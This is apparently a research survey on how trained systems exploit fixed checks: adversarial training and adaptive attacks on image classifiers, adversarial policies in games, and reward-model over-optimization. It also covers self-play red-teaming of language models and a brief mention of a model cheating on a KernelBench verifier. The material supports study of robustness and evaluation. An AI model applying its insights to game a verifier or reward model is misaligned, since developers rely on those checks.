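Earlier work on adversarial training had used only small datasets. Kurakin and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. After training with FGSM, their network correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had altered at ε = 8, so the attack made the images easier for the network to classify.

They called this *label leaking*. FGSM uses the correct label to choose how to change the image, and its changes are so simple and predictable that the network can learn to infer the label from them. The effect disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that ignores the correct label and pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. That explanation may be incomplete, since *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017)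 reports label leaking from attacks that did not use the correct label.

Removing the label from the attack did not make the network robust. The table gives its accuracy at ε = 16 after training with the least-likely-class attack.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class (used in training) | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
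| Many steps, correct label | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training on a single one-step attack protected the network against all the other one-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues tried, so testing with those attacks would not have revealed the problem. A held-out exploiter is therefore useful only if it searches differently from the one used in training.

They still thought the result offered some protection. Many-step attacks seldom *transfer*, meaning that images computed to fool one network seldom fool another. An attacker without access to the weights would therefore have to rely on one-step attacks, which the trained network seemed to resist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues tested this with the same network in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). These are its error rates under one-step attacks at ε = 16, alongside those of an ordinary network of the same design.

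| How the attack was computed | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| On the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| On a different, undefended network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| On the network itself, after a random move | 80.0% | 64.8% |

An attacker who could not see the trained network's weights did better than one who could. Taking a random step before calculating the gradient was even more effective. This step used half of the permitted change, and the error rate more than doubled. The loss curved sharply right next to each image, so the gradient there pointed in an unhelpful direction, but it became informative again a short distance away.

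Tramèr and colleagues also compared the one-step attack with a longer search. The one-step attack reached 19% of the longer search's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7% on the network trained against it. The perturbations that the attack computed on the trained network were weak even against undefended networks. Training had led the network to make the attack produce weak perturbations, and the researchers compared this to reward hacking.

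The proposed remedy, *ensemble adversarial training*, takes some of the training attacks from other networks whose weights never change, so training cannot weaken those attacks. The test used 20 attacks transferred from networks that were not used in training. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, the error rate under the worst of these attacks was 27.0%, down from 34.5% with ordinary one-step training. Its error rate on unaltered images rose only from 19.8% to 20.2%.

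Using more source networks hardly helped. For Inception v3, going from two to three lowered the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 34.0% to 33.4%, but raised the error rate under the direct one-step attack from 30.0% to 43.3%, because less of the training used that attack. The researchers concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attack from the network being trained, and that the variety of source networks added little. Ensemble training did not noticeably improve robustness against attackers who could read the weights and used the random move or several steps.

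Inception ResNet v2, trained this way, won the first round of a 2017 competition on defences. After its release, most of the top final entries built on it. The final winner averaged 95.3% accuracy over all submitted attacks but fell to 11.8% against some, while another entry kept at least 53.6% against every attack. An attacker who can choose among attacks will use the most effective one, so average accuracy is a poor measure of security.

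### Catastrophic overfitting

A one-step attack can also work well for much of training and then suddenly stop working, which Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) called *catastrophic overfitting* in *Fast is better than free*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, at ε = 8 and tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Unaltered images | PGD attack | Training time (minutes) |
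|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The collapse takes a couple of *epochs*, or passes through the training images. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes a run in which it came around epoch 13, when accuracy against FGSM jumped as accuracy against PGD dropped. The FGSM jump appeared on both training and test images, and Wong and colleagues found that PGD accuracy fell to zero even on the training images. Testing held-out images with FGSM would therefore have missed the failure, so the developers had to test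 with an attack they hadn't used in training.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the training attacks were too uniform. FGSM from the original image almost always changes a colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network almost never trains on changes in between. When PGD attacked a collapsed network, more of its changes were between those two values. Starting FGSM from a random point adds such changes to training, but a step of 16 pushes them back to ±ε, and the collapse returns.

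When started from a suitable random point, FGSM worked nearly as well for training as PGD, which takes much more computation. For small networks trained on handwritten digits, Wong and colleagues could calculate exactly whether any permitted change to an image would fool the network. At ε = 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), no permitted change could fool it on 96.8% of test images after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. These figures hold for every attack within that limit, including ones not yet invented, but the calculation was not feasible for larger networks. The researchers concluded that the training attack can be weak if its examples span the whole permitted range.

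The random start is an unreliable fix, though. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), a network trained with it lost all its robustness after about epoch 70, well beyond the 30 epochs used for the table above. Results can also vary with the random seed. Wong and colleagues trained ten networks on handwritten digits with an earlier type of random start, changing only the seed. The networks' accuracy under attack averaged about 35%, with a standard deviation of 36 percentage points, so a developer who trained only one could easily have judged the method either good or useless.

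Detecting the collapse takes little compute. Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy fell suddenly. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed switching to PGD training for a few batches when this happens, then returning to the faster attack. Under either scheme, PGD helps decide the final weights, so it is no longer a fully held-out exploiter. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few of the training attack's examples start to lower the loss they are supposed to raise. This could give an earlier warning without a second attack.

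In 2026, researchers were still studying what causes the problem and how to prevent it. *SORA* (2026) groups existing remedies into families, such as adding randomness or adjusting the step size, and proposes another method. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the problem to a backdoor, a learned response to a hidden trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) connects it to the network losing features that several classes share. The two explanations may be compatible, but neither has settled the cause.

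### Published defences under new attacks

Many developers tried to protect classifiers by other means, such as filtering the image or adding randomness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at one machine-learning conference, all supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven made the gradient missing, random or useless, so attacks that follow the gradient failed even though images that fooled the network still existed. The paper's own attacks, which approximated the missing gradients or averaged over the randomness, defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

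One of these defences, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that small changes in the image have no usable gradient. Its developers designed an attack for this encoding, trained a network against it, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, and accuracy fell to 30% because the developers had trained against too weak an attack. Ordinary PGD training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, so the network would have been more robust without it.

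In their own results, attacks transferred from another network had already reduced accuracy to 67%, which should not happen if an attack with full access is working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed this as a warning sign. They also argued that every evaluation should end with an adaptive attack on the finished defence, and compared this to measuring a model on test data. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack.

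The advice changed practice a great deal but improved results less. By 2020, nearly all new defence papers included an attack described as adaptive, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to lower the accuracy of all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, in most cases to about that of an undefended or baseline model. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had made the attack maximise a quantity that did not correspond to fooling the classifier, so even a perfect search could fail.

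Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how many defences fail in general. But they did not choose them for being easy to break, and the developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked. The developers of the other one did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that worked on every defence, and concluded that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several weak defences used together were not much harder to defeat than each alone.

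For language models too, resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of robustness until someone has tested the safeguard with attacks designed for it.

### Where multi-step training has held

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD at ε = 8. Athalye and colleagues later examined PGD training as one of nine defences and could not refute the claims made for it.

| Attack on the network | Accuracy |
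|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps (used in training) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 30 steps with a different loss function | 46.8% |

The stronger attacks cost the network only about four percentage points. Thermometer encoding lost 50 when it faced an attack other than its own.

Mądry and colleagues offered a reason. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were very similar, and no start led to a much worse perturbation than the others. One thorough search therefore gives a good estimate of what any other gradient-based search will find. In the example of the two exploiters, tester A and optimizer B would have nearly the same success rate as each other, both before and after patching. This pattern is empirical, and a rare, much worse perturbation could still exist.

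More recent measurements support them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, at ε = 4 with 100-step PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes one without gradients. For eleven of these networks, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. The best of the eleven fell from 56.1% to 53.6%. These results show that a collapse is avoidable, but the small gap partly reflects selection, because RobustBench ranks networks by their results under strong attacks and one that collapsed would not rank well.

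The claims have held, but the networks are far from secure. Mądry and colleagues' network still misclassified more than half of the images under attack, and adversarial training lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2%. They also found that a network needs enough capacity for this training to work. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same answer for every image, much like a verifier that rejects every submission.

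### Outside the permitted set

All these results apply only within *S*. Mądry and colleagues trained their handwritten-digit network against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), and its accuracy fell sharply when the attack slightly exceeded that limit. Other kinds of change, such as a small rotation, are outside *S*.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) showed that protection against one kind of change can conflict with protection against another. Its mathematical example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features, each slightly correlated with the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum then averages 200 times the label, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the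 label about 98% of the time.

An attacker who may change every feature by 0.04 can shift the sum by 400 and reverse its sign, but can barely affect the strong feature. A second attacker, who may make changes totalling 2, can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can barely affect the sum. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the first attacker and fails against the second, and one that relies on the sum does the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average less than 50% error over these two attacks, the same error rate as always giving the same answer.

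The trade-off is less extreme on real images, where networks trained on several kinds of change at once usually made 5 to 10 percentage points more errors against each kind than a network trained on that kind alone. Handwritten digits were an exception. A network trained on three kinds of pixel change seemed to resist all of them, but attacks that did not use gradients reduced its accuracy to 52%. It had learned to mask its gradients for two of the three kinds, so even multi-step training can fail as one-step training does. Tramèr and Boneh found the same masking in digit networks trained on only one kind of change. This casts doubt on Mądry and colleagues' report that their digit network also resisted a second kind, since they had tested it with PGD, which uses gradients.

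Training a network against each kind of attack separately may not protect it from combinations of them. Tramèr and Boneh combined a smaller rotation with smaller pixel changes, and the combination could fool networks more often than either kind of attack at full strength. An attacker who thinks of a new combination therefore has an advantage even over developers who trained against every attack on their list.

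PGD training has two advantages that most attempts to patch a specification lack. Developers can write down *S*, and they can search it well with a few gradient steps. In Go, they have only the first advantage, because the rules define the legal moves but finding a winning strategy takes far more computation. Developers of a verifier for open-ended work usually have neither. Even if the verifier runs in a separate container, an agent can submit almost any program, and no known search covers those programs as thoroughly as PGD covers small changes to an image.

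## Simulated robots, StarCraft and Core War: one opponent against many

If patching against one fixed exploiter leaves holes for another, developers could keep changing the exploiter. In *co-evolution*, attacker and defender improve against each other, either in turn or at the same time. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, an early paper on the idea, evolved programs that chased each other and argued that because every contest was different, there was "no danger of overfitting a static expert". But the programs could still overfit to each other, and later experiments showed how.

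### A runner and two adversaries

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The robots had trained for at least 680 million time steps against random older versions of their opponents. An adversarial blocker trained for only 20 million steps against a frozen copy of the runner, without access to its weights. It won 86% of games, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

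Seeing the adversary was enough to make the runner fall. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the runner's input with a fixed value, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games, but it did much worse than before against the normal blocker. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games against the ordinary runner. Testing the runner against strange but untrained opponents would therefore have suggested that it was robust.

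Gleave and colleagues then trained the runner further against the adversary, whose win rate dropped to around 10%. But the runner had forgotten how to play against the normal blocker. A second version, trained against either the adversary or a normal blocker at random, resisted the adversary about as well and forgot less. The normal blocker won 57% of games against this version, nine percentage points more than before the extra training.

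Newly trained adversaries beat both versions at least as often as the first adversary had beaten the original runner. They used a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over them. They also beat the original runner, so this weakness had existed before the extra training, and the first adversary had found a different weakness.

Gleave and colleagues considered the attacker's change of method some progress, because it now had to interfere physically and could no longer win by confusing the runner. They suggested that repeated training might protect against a range of adversaries. They had tried one round, and in later work on Go, nine rounds were not enough.

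### Several adversaries at once

In Go, the defender trained against one adversary at a time. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) compared training against one adversary with training against several, using three simulated walking robots. An adversary could change the robot's motor commands by up to a quarter of the largest command the robot could give, and its reward was the negative of the robot's. With several adversaries, each training episode used one of them, chosen at random. The adversaries started from different random weights, and nothing else forced them to differ.

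Vinitsky and colleagues explain the problem with one adversary by imagining a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If the adversary always blows from the north in a given situation, the robot learns to lean north. It then leans north even when there is no wind, and a south wind may knock it over. An adversary whose wind varies randomly around zero doesn't help much, because the robot learns that the pushes cancel out. With several adversaries, one can blow steadily from the north and another from the south, so the robot has to learn to stay upright in either wind.

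To test for overfitting, they repeated the training with different random seeds and swapped the adversaries between runs. Robots trained against one adversary earned high rewards against it but very low rewards against an adversary from any other run. A developer who checked only the final training reward would have missed this. Robots trained against three adversaries did well against those from every run. However, the swapped adversaries had trained against other robots, so this was not an adaptive attack. Averaging over each run's three adversaries could also hide one that worked.

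The robots also faced eight test conditions in which friction varied across parts of the body, which the adversaries could not fully imitate. These are average rewards over ten training runs:

| Robot | No adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries | Random friction and mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
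| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population helped a lot on Hopper and somewhat on Half-Cheetah. On Ant, three adversaries did only 2% better than one, and five did no better, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong for that robot.

The last column is for robots trained with random values of friction and mass, drawn from the ranges used to build the tests. This should have helped, and it did for two robots, but Half-Cheetah learned to do well at low friction and did much worse on average. Training on varied conditions can also fail if the optimizer can raise its average by neglecting some of them.

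More adversaries did not always help. Hopper's test reward rose up to roughly three adversaries and then began to fall. Vinitsky and colleagues kept total training constant, so each adversary in a larger population had less practice. They suspected but did not show that this caused the decline. They also had no good theory of why populations work. Several adversaries may approximate a random mixture of strategies, or may just make it more likely that one is strong.

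In a later experiment, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained new adversaries in two simple environments and measured how long each took to learn to exploit the defender. Defenders that had trained against larger populations of opponents took longer to exploit, but they could still be exploited.

### Why the latest opponent is not enough

In rock-paper-scissors, each new player can beat the last without any overall improvement. If the first player always throws rock and each later player learns the best reply to the one before, the second always throws paper, the third scissors, the fourth rock, and so on. Each new player beats its predecessor in every game, so a developer who monitors that win rate always sees 100%. But the 300th player throws scissors, just as the third did, and loses every game to anyone who throws rock.

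Now let each player reply to the average of all earlier players, a method called *fictitious play*. If *r*, *p* and *s* are the shares of earlier players who threw rock, paper and scissors, the expected scores are:

- rock: *s* − *p*
- paper: *r* − *s*
- scissors: *p* − *r*

Start with rock again, and let a new player copy its predecessor whenever two throws tie for best. The second player throws paper. The third faces an even mix of rock and paper, against which paper scores ½, scissors 0 and rock −½, so it throws paper too. The first ten players throw rock once, paper three times and scissors six times. The shares then approach one third each:

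| Players so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best average score anyone can get against this mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 32.5% | 35.1% | 32.4% | 0.026 |
| 10,000 | 34.0% | 32.8% | 33.2% | 0.008 |

Only the mix of players from the whole history becomes hard to exploit. The 10,000th player still throws paper every time and loses to scissors. To benefit from the mix, a developer has to pick a player from it at random for each game, or train one player that can vary its throws.

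Co-evolution researchers call the first pattern *cycling*. It can occur wherever A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) notes that such a cycle can look like real competition while neither side improves. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes several related failures. *Forgetting* occurs when a player can no longer beat an opponent it once beat, as happened to the runner with the normal blocker. *Overspecialisation* means learning to beat some opponents while neglecting others.

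*Disengagement* occurs when one side is so far ahead that the other has nothing to learn from. If every attack fails, the results don't show the attacker which attacks came closest, and they give the defender no reason to change. This happened in the blind KernelBench loop while Opus could still cheat. A verifier that rejects every submission causes the same problem from the other side.

One remedy is to keep old opponents. Rosin and Belew (1997), in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution*, tested three techniques on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe. One was the *hall of fame*, a store of good players from earlier generations that new players also have to face. Another changed how players earned credit, and the third selected a strong, varied set of opponents. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) points out that a hall of fame gains members every generation and becomes unwieldy. Some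 later methods keep only players that are unique and that no other stored player outperforms.

Old opponents help less with disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) wrote in *Caring versus Sharing* that few existing remedies dealt with it, and they proposed making the stronger side compete less aggressively. A tester can do something similar by giving a failing hacker the verifier's source code or an older verifier to practise on.

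According to *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019), earlier experiments had still shown no evidence of long-term global progress.

### The StarCraft league

That year, DeepMind published AlphaStar, which learned to play StarCraft II better than 99.8% of ranked human players. StarCraft is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. Many strategies beat some opponents and lose to others, so an agent that trains only against itself can cycle through strategies without improving overall. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a *league* of twelve learning agents in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The agents regularly added frozen copies of themselves to a common pool of opponents, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days.

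The league had three kinds of agent:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. They spent 35% of their games on self-play, 50% on past players of every kind, and the rest mainly on players they had forgotten how to beat and on past exploiters.
- Three *main exploiters* looked for weaknesses in the main agents. They did not have to be good at anything else. When one had beaten all three main agents in over 70% of games, or run out of time, it joined the pool and started again from a network that imitated human players.
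- Six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that nobody in the whole pool could beat. They sometimes started again too.

Restarting the exploiter matters because if it continued from its last success, it might keep refining the same attack, as some of the Go adversaries apparently did.

The main agents chose past opponents more often if they were harder to beat. If an agent beats a given opponent with probability *x*, it chose that opponent with a weight of (1 − *x*)*ᵖ*, where *p* controls how strongly it favours hard opponents. Take *p* = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 95%, 50% and 10% of the time. The weights are 0.0025, 0.25 and 0.81, so the agent plays them in about 0.2%, 24% and 76% of games. An even choice would give each a third. With an even choice from a pool of hundreds, one rare exploit would hardly affect the agent's average win rate, so the agent could ignore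 the exploit with little loss.

DeepMind tested these choices in shorter runs with one race and one map. Here the rating measures the main agent's strength against a set of test opponents. The last column measures how well a whole league does against another when each uses its best mix of players, so a higher figure means the league is harder to exploit.

| League | Rating | Performance as a population |
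|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters as well | 1,824 | 62% |

A lead of 284 points corresponds to winning about 76% of games under the paper's formula. But the test opponents were not fully independent. Forty were early players from DeepMind's full league, including 20 league exploiters, and only 17 had been trained separately to follow particular human strategies. A main agent that had practised against exploiters may have had an advantage against that set.

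Another comparison, with main agents only, measured forgetting. An agent that played only its latest version reached a rating of 1,519, but its lowest win rate against any past version averaged 46%. Playing all past versions equally often raised the lowest win rate to about 70%, but the agent learned slowly and its rating reached only 1,143. An even split between self-play and the weighted choice of past opponents gave the best rating, 1,540, with little forgetting.

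In the full league, recent main agents consistently beat older ones. Among the players of one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents. Most players were exploiters, which explains part of the difference but is unlikely to explain a ratio of 15,000 to 1. The exploiters cycled through specialised strategies, and the main agents had to learn to counter all of them.

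AlphaStar played people under an anonymous account, and the final version played only 30 games per race. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. The exploiters used to train AlphaStar had also missed some weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, a later paper, reports that exploiters given specific goals were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the league.

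### Core War

More recent work uses programs written by a language model to compare one fixed opponent with a growing history of opponents. These play Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which two or more programs, called *warriors*, share one memory and compete to make each other crash. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions, copy itself, or search the memory for enemies before attacking. Hobbyists have written hundreds of warriors, so it is easy to test new ones against opponents that played no part in their development.

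Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, had GPT-4.1 mini write warriors and modify them over many generations. First they ran a separate search of 1,000 steps against each of 294 human-written warriors. Without any search, the model's warriors beat 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. After the searches, 96.3% of the human-written warriors lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior.

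That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each human warrior had been the training target of one of the searches. A single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors on average, so a typical one lost to most opponents it had not trained on. Pooling the results of all the specialists hides this and makes the method look nearly complete.

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues ran 96 sequences, each starting from a different human-written warrior. In every round, the search produced a new warrior to beat its predecessors. The new warrior faced only the most recent predecessor in some sequences and up to ten in others. They then tested the warriors against 317 human-written programs. On average, the share of programs that a warrior beat or tied increased over the rounds, and one of the better warriors beat or tied 84.5%.

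The share also increased when each warrior faced only its immediate predecessor, which one would not expect from the rock-paper-scissors example. One reason may be that every search began with copies of all the earlier winners, so a new warrior could inherit code that had worked against older opponents. Facing ten past opponents instead of one still reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

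Warriors from different sequences also began to behave alike, although their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as weak convergence on a general-purpose strategy. It may also make separate runs less useful for testing each other, since their warriors increasingly win and lose against the same opponents. The human-written programs were a better test in that respect. But their programmers hadn't designed them to beat these warriors, so the experiment doesn't show how the warriors would do against someone who had studied them.

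### Training attackers and defenders together

Recent work applies the same idea to safety training for language models, in which an attacking model writes prompts meant to make a defending model misbehave. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), attackers trained against a fixed defender settled on a few similar prompts. Training both models together produced more varied attacks, and a more robust defender than training on a fixed set of attacks did. *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that attackers trained against a fixed defender worked mainly against that defender.

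Results differ on whether training both sides together is enough to keep attacks varied. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), which used a different training method, found that the variety of attacks tended to collapse, and warned that this may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar ones. *GPT-Red* may help explain the difference. Its developers began with a single defender and later used many, chosen to be robust in different ways. With many defenders, the attacker had to look for each one's particular weaknesses instead of settling on one attack that worked on everything.

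### How a specification differs from a player

Cycling is less of a danger for a written verifier than for a player. A player who switches from rock to paper can no longer beat scissors, but a verifier can apply all its checks to every submission. A check for a tampered clock still works after the fixer adds one for stored answers. In Zeng and colleagues' loop, patches accumulate, so old exploits stay blocked unless a later repair undoes an earlier one, as a merge on KernelBench did. Developers can easily catch a reopened exploit by keeping a hall of fame of every exploit and replaying them all after each repair.

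Replaying old exploits can't find new ones, however. The StarCraft league used exploiters to find those, but it also depended on human games for much of its variety. Every agent started from a network trained on 971,000 recorded games, and Vinyals and colleagues found the human data critical to performance.

A population of hackers drawn from one language model may lack that variety, because copies of a model can share its blind spots. If each tester has a 25% chance of finding a given hole, five independent testers will all miss it 24% of the time. But if the testers are copies of a model that never looks for half of all holes and finds the others half the time, each still has a 25% chance, and all five will miss the hole 52% of the time. Adding 45 more copies lowers that figure only to 50%, while adding one independent tester with the same 25% chance lowers it to 39%.

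## Reward models, rubrics and written rules revised against one policy

Code can check whether a kernel gives the right numbers, but not whether an essay is clear or advice is sound. For tasks like these, developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which they train a network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and use its score as the reward.

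A reward model's predictions are imperfect, and a policy in training can learn to exploit the errors. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the score from a fixed reward model almost always rises during training, while the quality of the answers as people would judge it rises for a time and then often falls. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

### The same reward model under two optimizers

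Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of paid human labellers. They used its choices between pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" reward models, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

The researchers optimized the proxy score in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, so each step starts from where the last one ended.

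To measure how far each method had moved the policy, they used the *KL divergence*. It is near zero when the optimized policy writes much the same answers as the original, and grows as the policy favours answers that the original would rarely write. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score follows

- for best-of-n: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- for reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

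The constant *α* describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and *β* describes how fast further optimization erodes the improvement. Both depend on the size of the reward model and its training data, and Gao and colleagues fitted them separately for each method.

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best stopping points. Best-of-n peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and has lost all its gains at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1) and has lost its gains at about 2.7 times that distance. Here is an example with invented constants:

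| | Best-of-n (*α* = 1, *β* = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (*α* = 0.6, *β* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest gold score | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 55 |
| KL divergence when all gains are lost | 25 | 403 |

For best-of-n, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for 1,000 answers per prompt and 10.0 for 60,000. In the example, the gold score has nearly reached its peak at 1,000 answers and has fallen only to 1.16 at 60,000. Reaching a divergence of 25 would take about 200 billion answers per prompt. A developer who tested only with best-of-n would therefore never see the reward model fail badly, yet reinforcement learning that continued to a divergence of 500 would leave the policy worse than when it started.

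Testing with reinforcement learning alone can also mislead. Any divergence up to 55 would seem safe, but best-of-n is already past its peak at a divergence of 10.

Gao and colleagues warned against using KL divergence to compare optimizers, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling use it up so differently. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the curves were much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. The two methods may therefore exploit many of the same errors and differ mainly in how far they exploit them. The exact shapes of the curves against *d* are also uncertain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and found that a quadratic in *d*, the best-of-n form,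 fitted about as well.

Changing the policy's size mattered less than changing the optimizer. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence that a repaired reward can remain useful for a larger policy of the same family, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

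Larger reward models and more preference data both delayed the decline. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues did not identify an explicit law for the amount of data. Developers who repair a reward model by adding data therefore have to measure the benefit.

### Training a reward model on attacks

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, added data from a deliberate attacker. Their loop, Adv-RM, has four steps:

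1. They train a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low.
2. They keep the answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.
3. They pair about 1,000 of these with good ordinary answers, mark the ordinary answer as the better one, and train a new reward model on the old and new data together.
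4. They attack the new reward model in the same way. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and they stopped.

Before any repair, human judges confirmed 100%, 83% and 79% of the attacker's attacks on three leading reward models. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another did not penalise gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third favoured answers without punctuation. Attacks on one of the models worked weakly on the other two, but attacks on either of those two did not work on the other.

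The repairs were to smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters. Policies trained against the repaired models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against ordinary ones. Their peak quality rose only a little in the synthetic tests, so the main benefit was that training could run longer before it did harm. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF.

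Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

Training also steers the attacker away from errors that the two reward models share, because its reward is the target's score minus a multiple of the second model's. The multiples tested were 8, 10 and 12. With a multiple of 10, an answer that scores 2 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 22, but an answer that both models overrate at 2 earns −18. An ordinary policy gets 2 from the target for either answer. Developers therefore learn little about the shared errors when the attack stops working.

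The policies in the final RLHF runs had played no part in the repairs and were trained afresh against the repaired reward models. But they started from the same Llama model as the attacker, used the same kind of reinforcement learning, and were trained to score well, not to find flaws. In one test before any repairs, an ordinary policy trained for three times too long produced a successful attack only about 8% of the time, compared with 99% or more for the dedicated attacker. Bukharin and colleagues tried other attacks, such as replacing words with synonyms, on unrepaired reward models, but the only deliberate attack they report on the repaired ones is their own.

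### Collecting new preferences each round

In *iterated RLHF*, the policy writes pairs of answers, people choose between them, and developers use those choices to train a new reward model and then a new policy. They repeat the process with the new policy's answers to keep the reward model accurate on the kind of answers it currently has to score.

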